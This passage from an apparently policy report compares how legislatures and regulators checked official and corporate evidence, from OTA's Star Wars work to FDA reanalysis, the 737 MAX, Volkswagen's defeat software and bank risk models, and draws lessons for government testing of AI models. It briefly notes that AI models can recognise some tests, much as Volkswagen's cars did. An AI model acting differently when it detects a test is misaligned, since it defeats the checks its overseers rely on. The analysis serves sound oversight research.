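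OTA followed up with slower and more formal work. Its full assessment in 1985 took a year and a half and was more favourable to a limited defence. It found that such a defence, combined with changes in how the US deployed its missiles, could protect "a substantial fraction" of them from a first strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*. OTA's *SDI* (1988), a study of the technology and its software, concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" when first used against a Soviet attack, the newspaper reported in *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*. This time OTA submitted the text to the Pentagon for security clearance, according to the newspaper's editorial *Catastrophic Failure*. So the Pentagon's complaints changed how OTA handled secrets but didn't stop it from publishing unwelcome conclusions.

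### Did contradiction or neutrality doom the office?

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and began cutting its staff. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, acknowledged that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had "good, solid professionals" but said other agencies did the same work. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. A plan to move a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service failed.

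Some people take this as proof that advisory bodies survive only by avoiding conflict. Ted Stevens, a Republican senator on OTA's board, warned in 1984 that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office by taking up such partisan issues. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". According to a 2004 article cited by the Congressional Research Service, the most significant reason for Republican opposition to reviving OTA was the belief that it was biased.

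But OTA lasted another eleven years after Carter's paper, and its annual budget grew by more than $6 million, though inflation accounted for some of the increase. Cato Unbound instead blames OTA's neutrality, which offended few people but also made the agency easy to do without. Bimber observed that OTA's role was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as those of its sister agencies. If its reports had arrived too late for one vote after another, few legislators would have noticed their absence.

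One closure isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right, and both could be partly true. The sister agencies are a useful comparison because they also contradicted powerful people but still exist.

### The bodies that survived

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), created in 1974, estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a congressional committee approves. Congress's own budget rules depend on those estimates, so even CBO's critics have a reason to keep it. *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget* (Cooper, 1992), written while Cooper was director of the SDI programme, attacked a CBO analysis of missile defence as "flawed". The budget procedure ensures that legislators get CBO's estimates in time, but they don't have to act on them. In 2025, CBO estimated that the Trump administration's main tax and spending bill would add more than $3 trillion to deficits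 over ten years. The White House disputed the estimate, and Congress passed the bill.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked a missile-defence claim more directly than Carter could. The army had reported that an interceptor hit its target in a 1984 test, and some people later suspected a hoax. GAO went through the records, and its *Ballistic Missile Defense* reports that the data were consistent with a real collision and that the interceptor's own sensor had guided it at the end. A plan to fake a result in the earlier tests if necessary had not affected their outcomes. However, the testers had made the target easier for the sensor to find, and the Pentagon had not disclosed this. The army's claim was true but less impressive than Congress had been led to think, and checking only whether the collision happened would not have revealed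 this.

GAO also took over some of OTA's work. In 2002 it ran a trial technology assessment of biometric border checks, with advice from 35 outside experts. It had produced 16 assessments by 2019, when it opened a science and technology team with 49 analysts. The team has since grown to more than 100. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that GAO and the other remaining bodies lack the structure and autonomy that made OTA successful. The missile audit suggests GAO has its own advantage, because its auditors are used to asking for the underlying records.

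Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, reviews research, interviews experts and writes short briefings for members of Parliament, without recommending policies. A legislator could learn from a good POST briefing what AI safety researchers disagree about, but not whether a particular company's test was sound.

| Body | What it works from | Who approves publication | Decision it feeds into |
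|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Agency information and outside experts | Its congressional board, for full reports | None in particular |
| CBO | Its own models and agency data | CBO | Votes on bills and budgets |
| GAO | Agency records, which it has a legal right to see | GAO, after the agency has commented | Congressional oversight of agencies |
| POST | Published research and interviews | POST, after outside review | None in particular |

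Some of these bodies contradicted official claims while others mostly summarised what was known, a difference that staff quality doesn't explain. Carter and the GAO auditors had access to material behind the public claim, a question that could be answered "no", and the freedom to publish without the Pentagon's agreement. POST usually asks what is known about a subject, and a fair answer rarely contradicts anyone in particular. Contradicting a claim also didn't require recommending a policy, since Carter's paper took no position on whether to deploy a limited defence.

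### Units that evaluate government programmes

Other bodies check whether public programmes work. The US Evidence Act of 2018 requires large federal agencies to appoint evaluation officers and publish plans for what they intend to study. Britain's What Works Network, launched in 2013, links centres that collect research on subjects such as education and policing. Some of these centres also pay for new trials. Since 2021 the Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, has pressed departments to evaluate more of their spending.

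Evaluation units had a lot of unevaluated spending to address. In 2021, the UK's National Audit Office reported on an earlier government analysis of £432 billion of spending on major projects, which found that only 8% had robust evaluation plans and 64% had no evaluation arrangements. Ministers could therefore claim success for most of this spending with little risk that an official study would prove them wrong.

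Evaluation is also easy to cut. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled contracts that it valued at almost $900 million at the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, and the following month it laid off most of the institute's staff. The Evidence Act's requirement to plan evaluations stayed in force, but it achieves little without the money and staff to carry them out.

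### What complete records can show

Some evaluation units have tested published research as well as government programmes. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid fine, without changing people's options or financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) uses the full trial records of two American "nudge units", one working with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. It compares 126 of their randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals.

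The average nudge in trials published in journals raised the share of people doing what the letter or message encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the units' trials.

Sample size explains a lot of this. The median treatment group in the journal trials had 484 people, enough to detect an effect of 6.3 points 80% of the time. In a trial of that size, a result has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 1.4 points, a significant result would overstate it at least threefold. The units' median group had 10,006 people, so their trials could detect an effect that small without exaggerating it.

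This would do little harm if journals published every trial, because low estimates would balance the high ones. But DellaVigna and Linos estimated that only about one in ten trials without a significant result is published. The journal version of their *RCTs to scale* (2022) attributes about 70% of the gap to this selection, which the small samples made worse. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. For instance, academics used more face-to-face contact, while the units mostly sent letters and emails.

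The units had recorded every trial, and 87% of the trials had never appeared in an academic paper, so nobody could have measured this gap from the journals alone. Similarly, a government that reads only what AI developers publish may see many accurate results and still get the wrong overall picture.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the units' average effect. The median forecast was 4 points, but people who worked in nudge units predicted 1.95, much closer to the actual effect. This fits the theory that doing research helps people judge it, although some of the nudge unit staff may have known their own units' results.

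### Whether officials act on results

Governments may not act on a finding even when it is accurate. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 nudge trials in 30 US cities and found that the cities went on using the tested message in only 27% of cases. These trials should have been easy to act on, because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and lawyers and politicians had already raised any objections.

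The results made surprisingly little difference to which messages cities adopted. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had a significant positive effect and 25% of those that appeared to make things worse. Of the 15 staff who said they remembered the results years later, 14 recalled them correctly, so ignorance was not the main problem.

Whether the city had already been sending some version of the message mattered far more. If it had, it adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases. If the trial had introduced a new message, the city kept it in only 6 of 52. That gap was 55 percentage points, while researchers and nudge-unit staff had expected 11. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to inertia. Changing the words of a letter that goes out every month is easy, but somebody has to decide to send a new one, find the staff and keep doing it. They estimate that the cities got only a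 third of the improvement that adopting every effective message would have brought. When they asked city employees what would help, priority from decision-makers was a key answer, and stronger evidence was among the least popular.

This supports the explanation that OTA suffered from having no fixed place in Congress's procedures. It also suggests that an AI test result is more likely to be used if an official already has to make a decision about the model and is waiting for the result.

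An experiment in Brazil was more encouraging. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a town was sending reminders by 10 percentage points, from 32% among towns whose mayors had not been invited. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation itself raised adoption by only about 4 points.

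In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues let 764 municipal officials use lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to buy the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials would give up tickets worth about $36. They put more weight on large studies than on small ones, though probably less than a statistician would have, and about a quarter didn't change their minds. On average, they were no more receptive to results that confirmed their existing views than to results that contradicted them.

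The mayors may have done better than the American cities partly because they had the authority to start something new, but inertia probably affected them too. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, the session seemed to persuade a larger share of the towns that were already sending reminders than of those that were not, although they caution that another model could explain this pattern.

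Both studies concern cheap policies that hardly anyone had a reason to oppose. No company would lose money if a Brazilian town sent reminder letters, and nobody hired experts to find fault with the trials. Carter's paper threatened a major defence programme, and within six weeks it drew a demand for its withdrawal. Officials who check a frontier model before a profitable release should expect a response more like the one Carter's paper received.

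## What happened when regulators checked companies' evidence, and when they trusted it?

The Pentagon could continue its programme despite Ashton Carter's paper because the Office of Technology Assessment had no say over it. Regulators usually do have a say. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug or airliner until an agency approves it, so the agency always needs evidence. But it can grant approval without examining that evidence closely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recalculates the results of drug trials from individual patients' records, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX. Companies produce most of the evidence in both industries, but the regulators differ in how much of it they see and how many staff they have who can understand it.

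### Reanalysing drug trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug pays for the clinical trials, runs them and analyses the results. It then sends the FDA its conclusions along with the data on each patient, and FDA staff do their own analysis. According to the agency's handbook chapter *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a medical reviewer may disagree with the company about which patients to count, test the drug's effectiveness again on a different selection, and pass any discrepancy to a statistician. Turner (2005), in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*, adds that reviewers typically go back to the protocol, the plan the company submitted before the trial, which lets them see whether the company changed its hypothesis after it knew the results.

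The FDA also sends auditors to some of the trial sites. According to the National Academies, the clinical reviewer helps choose the sites, and the auditors check how the trial assigned patients to treatments, who was eligible, and every death or serious side effect, patient by patient. The FDA reanalyses the data and inspects the people who collected it, but it hardly ever reruns a trial or conducts a new one. If it wants more evidence, it tells the company to produce it.

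*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged that 51% had. Of the 36 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, and 11 appeared in a way that made them look positive. The FDA knew about the missing trials because companies have to notify it before they test an unapproved drug on patients.

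Reanalysis doesn't always weaken a company's results. *Agreements and Discrepancies between FDA Reports and Journal Papers on Biologic Agents*, a study of arthritis drugs, found that FDA and journal figures differed in 24 of 61 comparisons, in both directions. Eleven of those differences were statistically significant.

The FDA can also respond slowly to a warning. Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. A large trial published the next year found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, and the FDA received data on three heart attacks that the journal paper had left out. Merck argued that the older drug might protect the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so no reanalysis could settle the question. The FDA added the heart risk to the label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a placebo-controlled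 trial confirmed the danger.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) judges many of the same drugs with less data. *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence* describes the dossiers the EMA received as mainly text, with results that the companies' statisticians had already aggregated. The EMA can ask for the patient-level data but does not get it by default, as Rueckbeil (2024) explained in *Clinical trials raw data pilot*.

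In September 2022 the European Medicines Agency began a pilot in which companies volunteered raw data from clinical studies, and by the end of 2023 it had covered five applications. The agency's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports that 83% of the participants who answered a survey saw some added value. Reviewers sent companies fewer questions because they could work out some of the answers themselves, and the data helped most with complex or contentious applications. The pilot also showed that European regulators needed more statistical programmers and biostatisticians. This evidence is fairly weak because it consists of participants' opinions and doesn't show how many decisions changed. But it suggests that regulators with a right to raw data will need more specialist staff as soon as they use it.

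### Fees, deadlines and rushed decisions

The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the industry paid for part of that growth. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees towards the review of their drugs, and in return the FDA aims to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline. Fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. For fiscal year 2026, PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing* puts total fees at about $1.43 billion, and the fee for each application that needs clinical data at $4.68 million. A company seeking US approval can't take its application to a more lenient regulator, so it has less leverage over the FDA than a client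 has over a private auditor.

FDA drug reviews got faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) compares an average of more than 29 months in 1992 with a current median of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the whole improvement to the fees drug companies pay the FDA, and it wants Congress to renew them before they expire in September 2027. The speedup itself isn't disputed. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* cites a fall from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

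Faster drug reviews may have let more safety problems through. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the analysis, and the researchers published a revised version that still found the link.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Priority drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. The approval rate then dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. Nothing similar happened before 1992. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, then in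 the tenth after the deadline moved to 10 months in 1997. That shift is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the bunching.

The study then followed 337 drugs after approval. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. If 5% of other drugs later received such a warning, for example, about 15% of those approved just before a deadline would.

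The evidence that deadlines bunch decisions is strong, but whether the bunching has hurt patients is still unclear. Difficult drugs may keep reviewers busy until the deadline and also cause more safety problems afterwards, whether or not anyone rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before 1992, and they still found a link between deadline approvals and later safety problems. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables and that the data contained clear errors. When they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's earlier objection, so they weren't neutral. Safety withdrawals are so rare that reclassifying a handful of drugs could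 change the estimate considerably.

Fees and legal powers haven't protected the FDA from losing staff either. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, describes an agency still short of staff in November 2026 after the previous year's layoffs and early retirements. The pressure for speed continued. The commissioner who resigned in 2026 had launched an even faster review scheme, but Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the agency has quietly shelved it.

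### Taking a company's model apart

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the National Health Service should pay for a drug. The company selling the drug submits a computer model of what it costs for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) it adds, where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in worse health. A drug that costs £30,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY costs £60,000 per QALY. For many years, NICE's normal limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, with a higher limit for drugs that extended the lives of dying patients.

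A trial may follow patients for a year or two, but the model has to cover the rest of their lives, so its result depends largely on assumptions about what happens after the trial. In the example above, suppose the benefit fades sooner than the company expects and the drug adds only 0.3 QALYs. The cost per QALY then rises to £100,000, even though the trial data are the same.

NICE has a publicly funded university group look for mistakes in the company's working model, rather than building a rival model from scratch. *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer*, written by one of these groups, describes how the group checked whether the submission followed NICE's methods, judged whether the company had interpreted the evidence properly, and pointed out other evidence and interpretations. The group also varied key assumptions in the model to see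 how much the result changed. The model is confidential, so other outsiders can't repeat the exercise.

The appraisal of venetoclax, a leukaemia drug, shows how much reviewers can change a company's estimate of cost-effectiveness. *Venetoclax for Treating Chronic Lymphocytic Leukaemia* describes how they corrected the patients' starting age and the way the company had applied some of its statistics, and added the harm done by side effects, which the model had ignored. Most importantly, they replaced the data on how long patients would live without the drug. The cost per QALY rose substantially, to £55,476 for one group of patients and £77,779 for another, both above the £50,000 that NICE then accepted for end-of-life drugs. NICE allowed the drug only through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for promising treatments while companies collect more data.

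Reviewers routinely raise objections like these. *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations*, which covered cancer drugs in three countries, found that NICE criticised the company's estimate of overall survival in 61% of its appraisals. In 47%, it criticised the assumption that the drug's benefit would outlast the trial. In Canada, *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* identified 50 cases where reviewers thought the company's model covered too many years, and in 49 of them the reviewers shortened it. From 2012 to 2018, the companies' cost-effectiveness ratios showed no significant trend, while the upper end of the reviewers' estimates rose by 19% a year.

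Reviewers' criticisms don't always change the decision, and a company that expects them to discount its figures has a reason to submit overly favourable ones. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a regulator dealing with such a company can only guess how much it is exaggerating. But NICE's reviewers can open the company's economic model, change the doubtful number and see how the result changes.

### Borrowing engineers from NASA

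In 2009 and 2010, growing numbers of drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Many critics instead blamed the electronic throttle, in which software replaces the cable between the pedal and the engine. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had to judge this technology with few staff who understood it.

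NHTSA had already concluded that the electronics weren't the cause, according to Edmunds' *NASA Says Vehicle Electronic Throttles Safe*. But Henry Waxman, who chaired the House committee investigating the matter, said NHTSA officials had told his staff that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. Its conclusion was therefore unlikely to convince many people, so NHTSA asked NASA to investigate.

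NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes how its engineers studied the throttle's circuits, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that they had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. NASA cautioned in its report that a lack of proof did not make such a fault impossible. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, omitted that caution when he declared that "the jury is back", as IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* reported.

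Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of NHTSA, complained that the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, testified about defects in the code. Barr, who had spent much longer studying the code than NASA, also testified that NASA believed the computer's memory had a protection against errors that it lacked, because Toyota had told NASA it was there. A jury can't settle an engineering question, and NASA may still have been right about the accidents, but it had apparently relied on Toyota for a basic fact about the hardware even though it had the source code.

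The National Academies later reviewed the affair and concluded that NHTSA's earlier decisions to close its investigations were justified. But they found it troubling that the agency couldn't answer questions about electronics convincingly without NASA's help. NASA's engineers also took their knowledge of Toyota's code back to their usual work, so the arrangement did little to prepare NHTSA for the next dispute about software. Toyota had failings outside its code too, and paid a fine of nearly $16.4 million for being slow to report the incidents.

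### When Boeing's employees approved Boeing's aeroplane

The FAA authorises manufacturers' employees to do part of its certification work. They check designs against FAA rules and sign documents on the agency's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which changed how the aeroplane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set it off repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

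Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at high speed and to move the horizontal part of the tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked and had been too little involved to judge Boeing's assumptions about it. Different parts of the FAA had received fragments of information about the change, but nobody there had put them together.

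The House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020) found that Boeing had also withheld bad news. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing continued to assume in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

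Ignorance doesn't excuse everything the FAA did, since the regulator, as with Vioxx, had a warning in its own files. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aeroplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later.

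Congress reformed the delegation system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve the people who act for it and review any new safety-critical feature before delegating work on it. Manufacturers have to disclose more about systems like MCAS, and managers who pressure the FAA's representatives face penalties. In 2019, the FAA had taken back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It began sharing that job with Boeing again in September 2025.

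### A laboratory test that cars could recognise

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator checked Volkswagen's emissions. They had laboratories, engineers, a legal limit for each pollutant and the power to keep a car off the market. But their standard test ran cars on rollers in a published driving pattern, which Volkswagen's software recognised from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road. The cars passed for years, with results that were accurate for the laboratory but not for the road.

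The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found Volkswagen's excess emissions while hoping to show that diesel cars could be clean. In 2013 it paid West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. The project cost less than $100,000. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The two Volkswagens then passed the standard test in California's laboratory, so faulty engines couldn't explain their high emissions on the road.

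After a university study found a discrepancy in the emissions of Volkswagen's diesels, the company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The regulators then made it clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation, which was pressure the university could not apply. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

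European authorities could have discovered the cheating software sooner. By 2011, the European Commission's own research centre had published measurements showing that diesel cars emitted far more pollution on the road than in the laboratory. The national authorities that approved the cars did not then search for cheating software. AI models can also recognise some tests, though this may happen without deliberate cheating by their developers.

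### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Riskier loans require more capital. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50, so at a requirement of 8% the bank needs €4 of capital. At a weight of 30%, it needs €2.40. International rules that many countries adopted around 2007 let large banks calculate these weights with their own models, once a supervisor had approved the models. A bank could therefore reduce its capital requirement by estimating that its borrowers were less likely to default.

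Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), studied how German banks used this freedom. The banks introduced their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed weights. This let the researchers compare loans within a bank, under the same management and business conditions. In the working-paper version, they report that banks underestimated default rates for loans under the models by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Those loans also defaulted more often than loans under fixed weights, yet had lower risk weights.

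An honest modelling mistake could explain some of that, since few people foresaw the financial crisis. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans covered by their models, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were riskier than the banks had reported to the supervisor.

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos detected bias in banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults. Several US banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. These estimates should be similar, but banks short of capital systematically reported lower risk than the other lenders did. Across a portfolio, the gap could reach 1 percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third, for instance from 9% to 12%. The bias was larger for riskier and more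 opaque loans, where a supervisor would find it hardest to prove.

Supervisors have since examined banks' models more closely. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of internal models at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. Its corrections added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets that the models covered. International rules now also limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its total risk-weighted assets below what fixed weights would give.

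### What separated the catches from the misses

| Case | Who produced the evidence | What the regulator could see | Expertise it had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The drug company | Patient data, trial plans and trial sites | 2,395 drug-centre staff in 2005 | Knew of failed trials missing from journals, but acted slowly on Vioxx |
| NICE | The drug company | The working cost model | A university group for each appraisal | Often disputes survival estimates |
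| Toyota | Toyota, drivers and NASA | Cars, complaints and source code | Little in electronics until NASA came | Found no electronic cause, which a later expert witness disputed |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | Fragments of Boeing's analysis | About 45 people overseeing 1,500 | Missed the change to MCAS |
| Volkswagen | Volkswagen and official laboratories | How cars behaved in a known test | Engineers and laboratories | Missed the cheating until outsiders drove the cars |
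| Bank models | The banks | Models and loan records | Supervisors who approved the models | Accepted estimates that were too low |

The number of experts a regulator has explains less about whether it catches problems than one might expect. The EPA had many experts, but a small university team found what they had missed by testing the cars on the road. Bank supervisors could inspect the models and still accepted estimates that were too low. It seems to matter more whether someone can run a check the company hasn't prepared for, such as splitting the patients differently, changing a survival curve, driving on a hilly road or asking another bank about the same borrower. Expertise helps people think of such checks and interpret the results. The EMA's pilot and NHTSA's embarrassment show how hard this is without expertise.

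These cases aren't a random sample, because people write reports about disasters and frauds but rarely investigate the thousands of times a regulator trusted a company and nothing went wrong.

### Why regulators delegate anyway

Aviation has a good record with delegation. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that people outside the FAA did more than 90% of its certification work. From February 2009 until January 2025, no large US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Many things make flying safe, so this record doesn't prove that delegation helps, but it's hard to argue that delegation makes aircraft dangerous in general.

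Ending delegation would also be expensive. After the second MAX crash, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the FAA would struggle to hire people who knew a new aeroplane as well as its designers did. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* therefore asked for more FAA involvement and better protection for the employees who act on the agency's behalf, but did not call for an end to delegation.

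Even the FDA leaves the most expensive part of its work, running the trials, to the companies. There is also a decent case for letting banks use their own risk models. When regulators fix the risk weights, a bank needs the same capital for a careful loan as for a reckless one in the same category, which rewards it for choosing the reckless one if that pays more interest.

Regulators will always leave some of the work to companies, so they have to decide which parts to keep. The FAA kept too little of the MCAS review because it had judged an earlier, milder version of the system. A regulator could safely delegate routine checks on a familiar design, but it should do its own review when the design changes or when its own assumptions turn out to be wrong. It also needs to learn of the change from someone whose career doesn't depend on keeping quiet.

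### What carries over to AI

Drug reviewers have two advantages that AI testers lack. First, they have settled endpoints, outcomes such as survival or blood pressure that doctors accept as evidence that a drug works, and the company usually names its main endpoint before the trial starts. Second, a drug can't legally be sold until they approve it, so they can delay it if they have doubts. AISI can't delay a model's release, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what score on the bacteriophage task would have changed the company's verdict on Mythos 5.2. Officials could reanalyse every transcript from that task, as the FDA would, and still not know whether the result was reassuring.

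The FDA also had far more time. The deadlines that Carpenter and colleagues studied gave it between six and twelve months, while Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Although some AI tests run much faster than a drug review, reading transcripts and arguing about what they mean isn't much faster.

Regulators of drugs, aircraft and banks can also learn from outcomes. Patients report side effects, and investigators recover flight recorders. Thousands of borrowers default each year, and Behn and colleagues used those defaults to show that banks' risk estimates were wrong. Everyday AI failures, such as successful jailbreaks, could provide similar data. But regulators can't wait for pandemics or catastrophic hacks to provide data before they check claims about those risks.

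A drug's chemical composition also stays the same after approval. Like MCAS, AI can change after testers examine it. Developers update their models and connect them to new tools, so a system tested in spring may be able to do more by autumn. Testers would therefore need a right to hear about changes as well as a right to test.

Other practices would transfer more easily. The FDA knows about unpublished trials because companies tell it about trials before starting them. A developer could notify a government before running any test it planned to use to decide whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Officials would then know if a result was missing from the system card, even if they disagreed with the developer about what counted as dangerous. The rule would have to exempt the informal experiments that engineers routinely run, and a developer might relabel an awkward test as one of those.

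NICE's approach suits claims that depend on a chain of assumptions. If a developer argues that its safeguards make a misuse disaster sufficiently unlikely, it could give reviewers a working copy of the calculation, and they could change the inputs they doubt. But few developers express their safety claims as calculations that anyone could rerun.

Plosser and Santos's design might be the cheapest to copy. Several developers could assess the same model with their own tests, and officials could see whether the model's maker rated it safer than rivals did. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Rivals are biased too, and might be inclined to find fault, but a government could learn a good deal from where the companies disagreed. It would still need its own staff to work out which company was right.

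## How much testing capacity do governments have, and how much would they need?

Few governments employ people who could settle a technical dispute between two AI developers. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), compared the situation to the early factory laws, which achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The factory inspectorate that Britain set up in 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI is better placed, with over a hundred technical experts and only a handful of frontier developers to watch, although those developers release new models more often than mills replaced their machinery. CAISSI has far less money and fewer staff than AISI.

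### What AISI has

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £240 million for AISI in its long-term spending plans of June 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. The annual increase depends on how long the new money has to last, but if AISI spends it evenly over three years, its budget will rise to about £106 million a year.

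The £120 million was part of a package worth more than £700 million, but most of the rest has little to do with checking developers' claims. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and a £100 million laboratory for detecting biological threats. Both will probably recruit from the same small pool of specialists as AISI.

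AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, though it doesn't own the machines. They can't run a closed model unless the developer shares the weights. Otherwise, AISI sends tasks to the model on the company's servers. The public machines are more useful for AISI's own experiments and for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Ordinary civil service pay would attract few AI researchers, so AISI recruits specialists directly and adds a technical allowance to their basic salaries. In 2025 it advertised most technical roles at between £65,000 and £145,000. Its senior researchers have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

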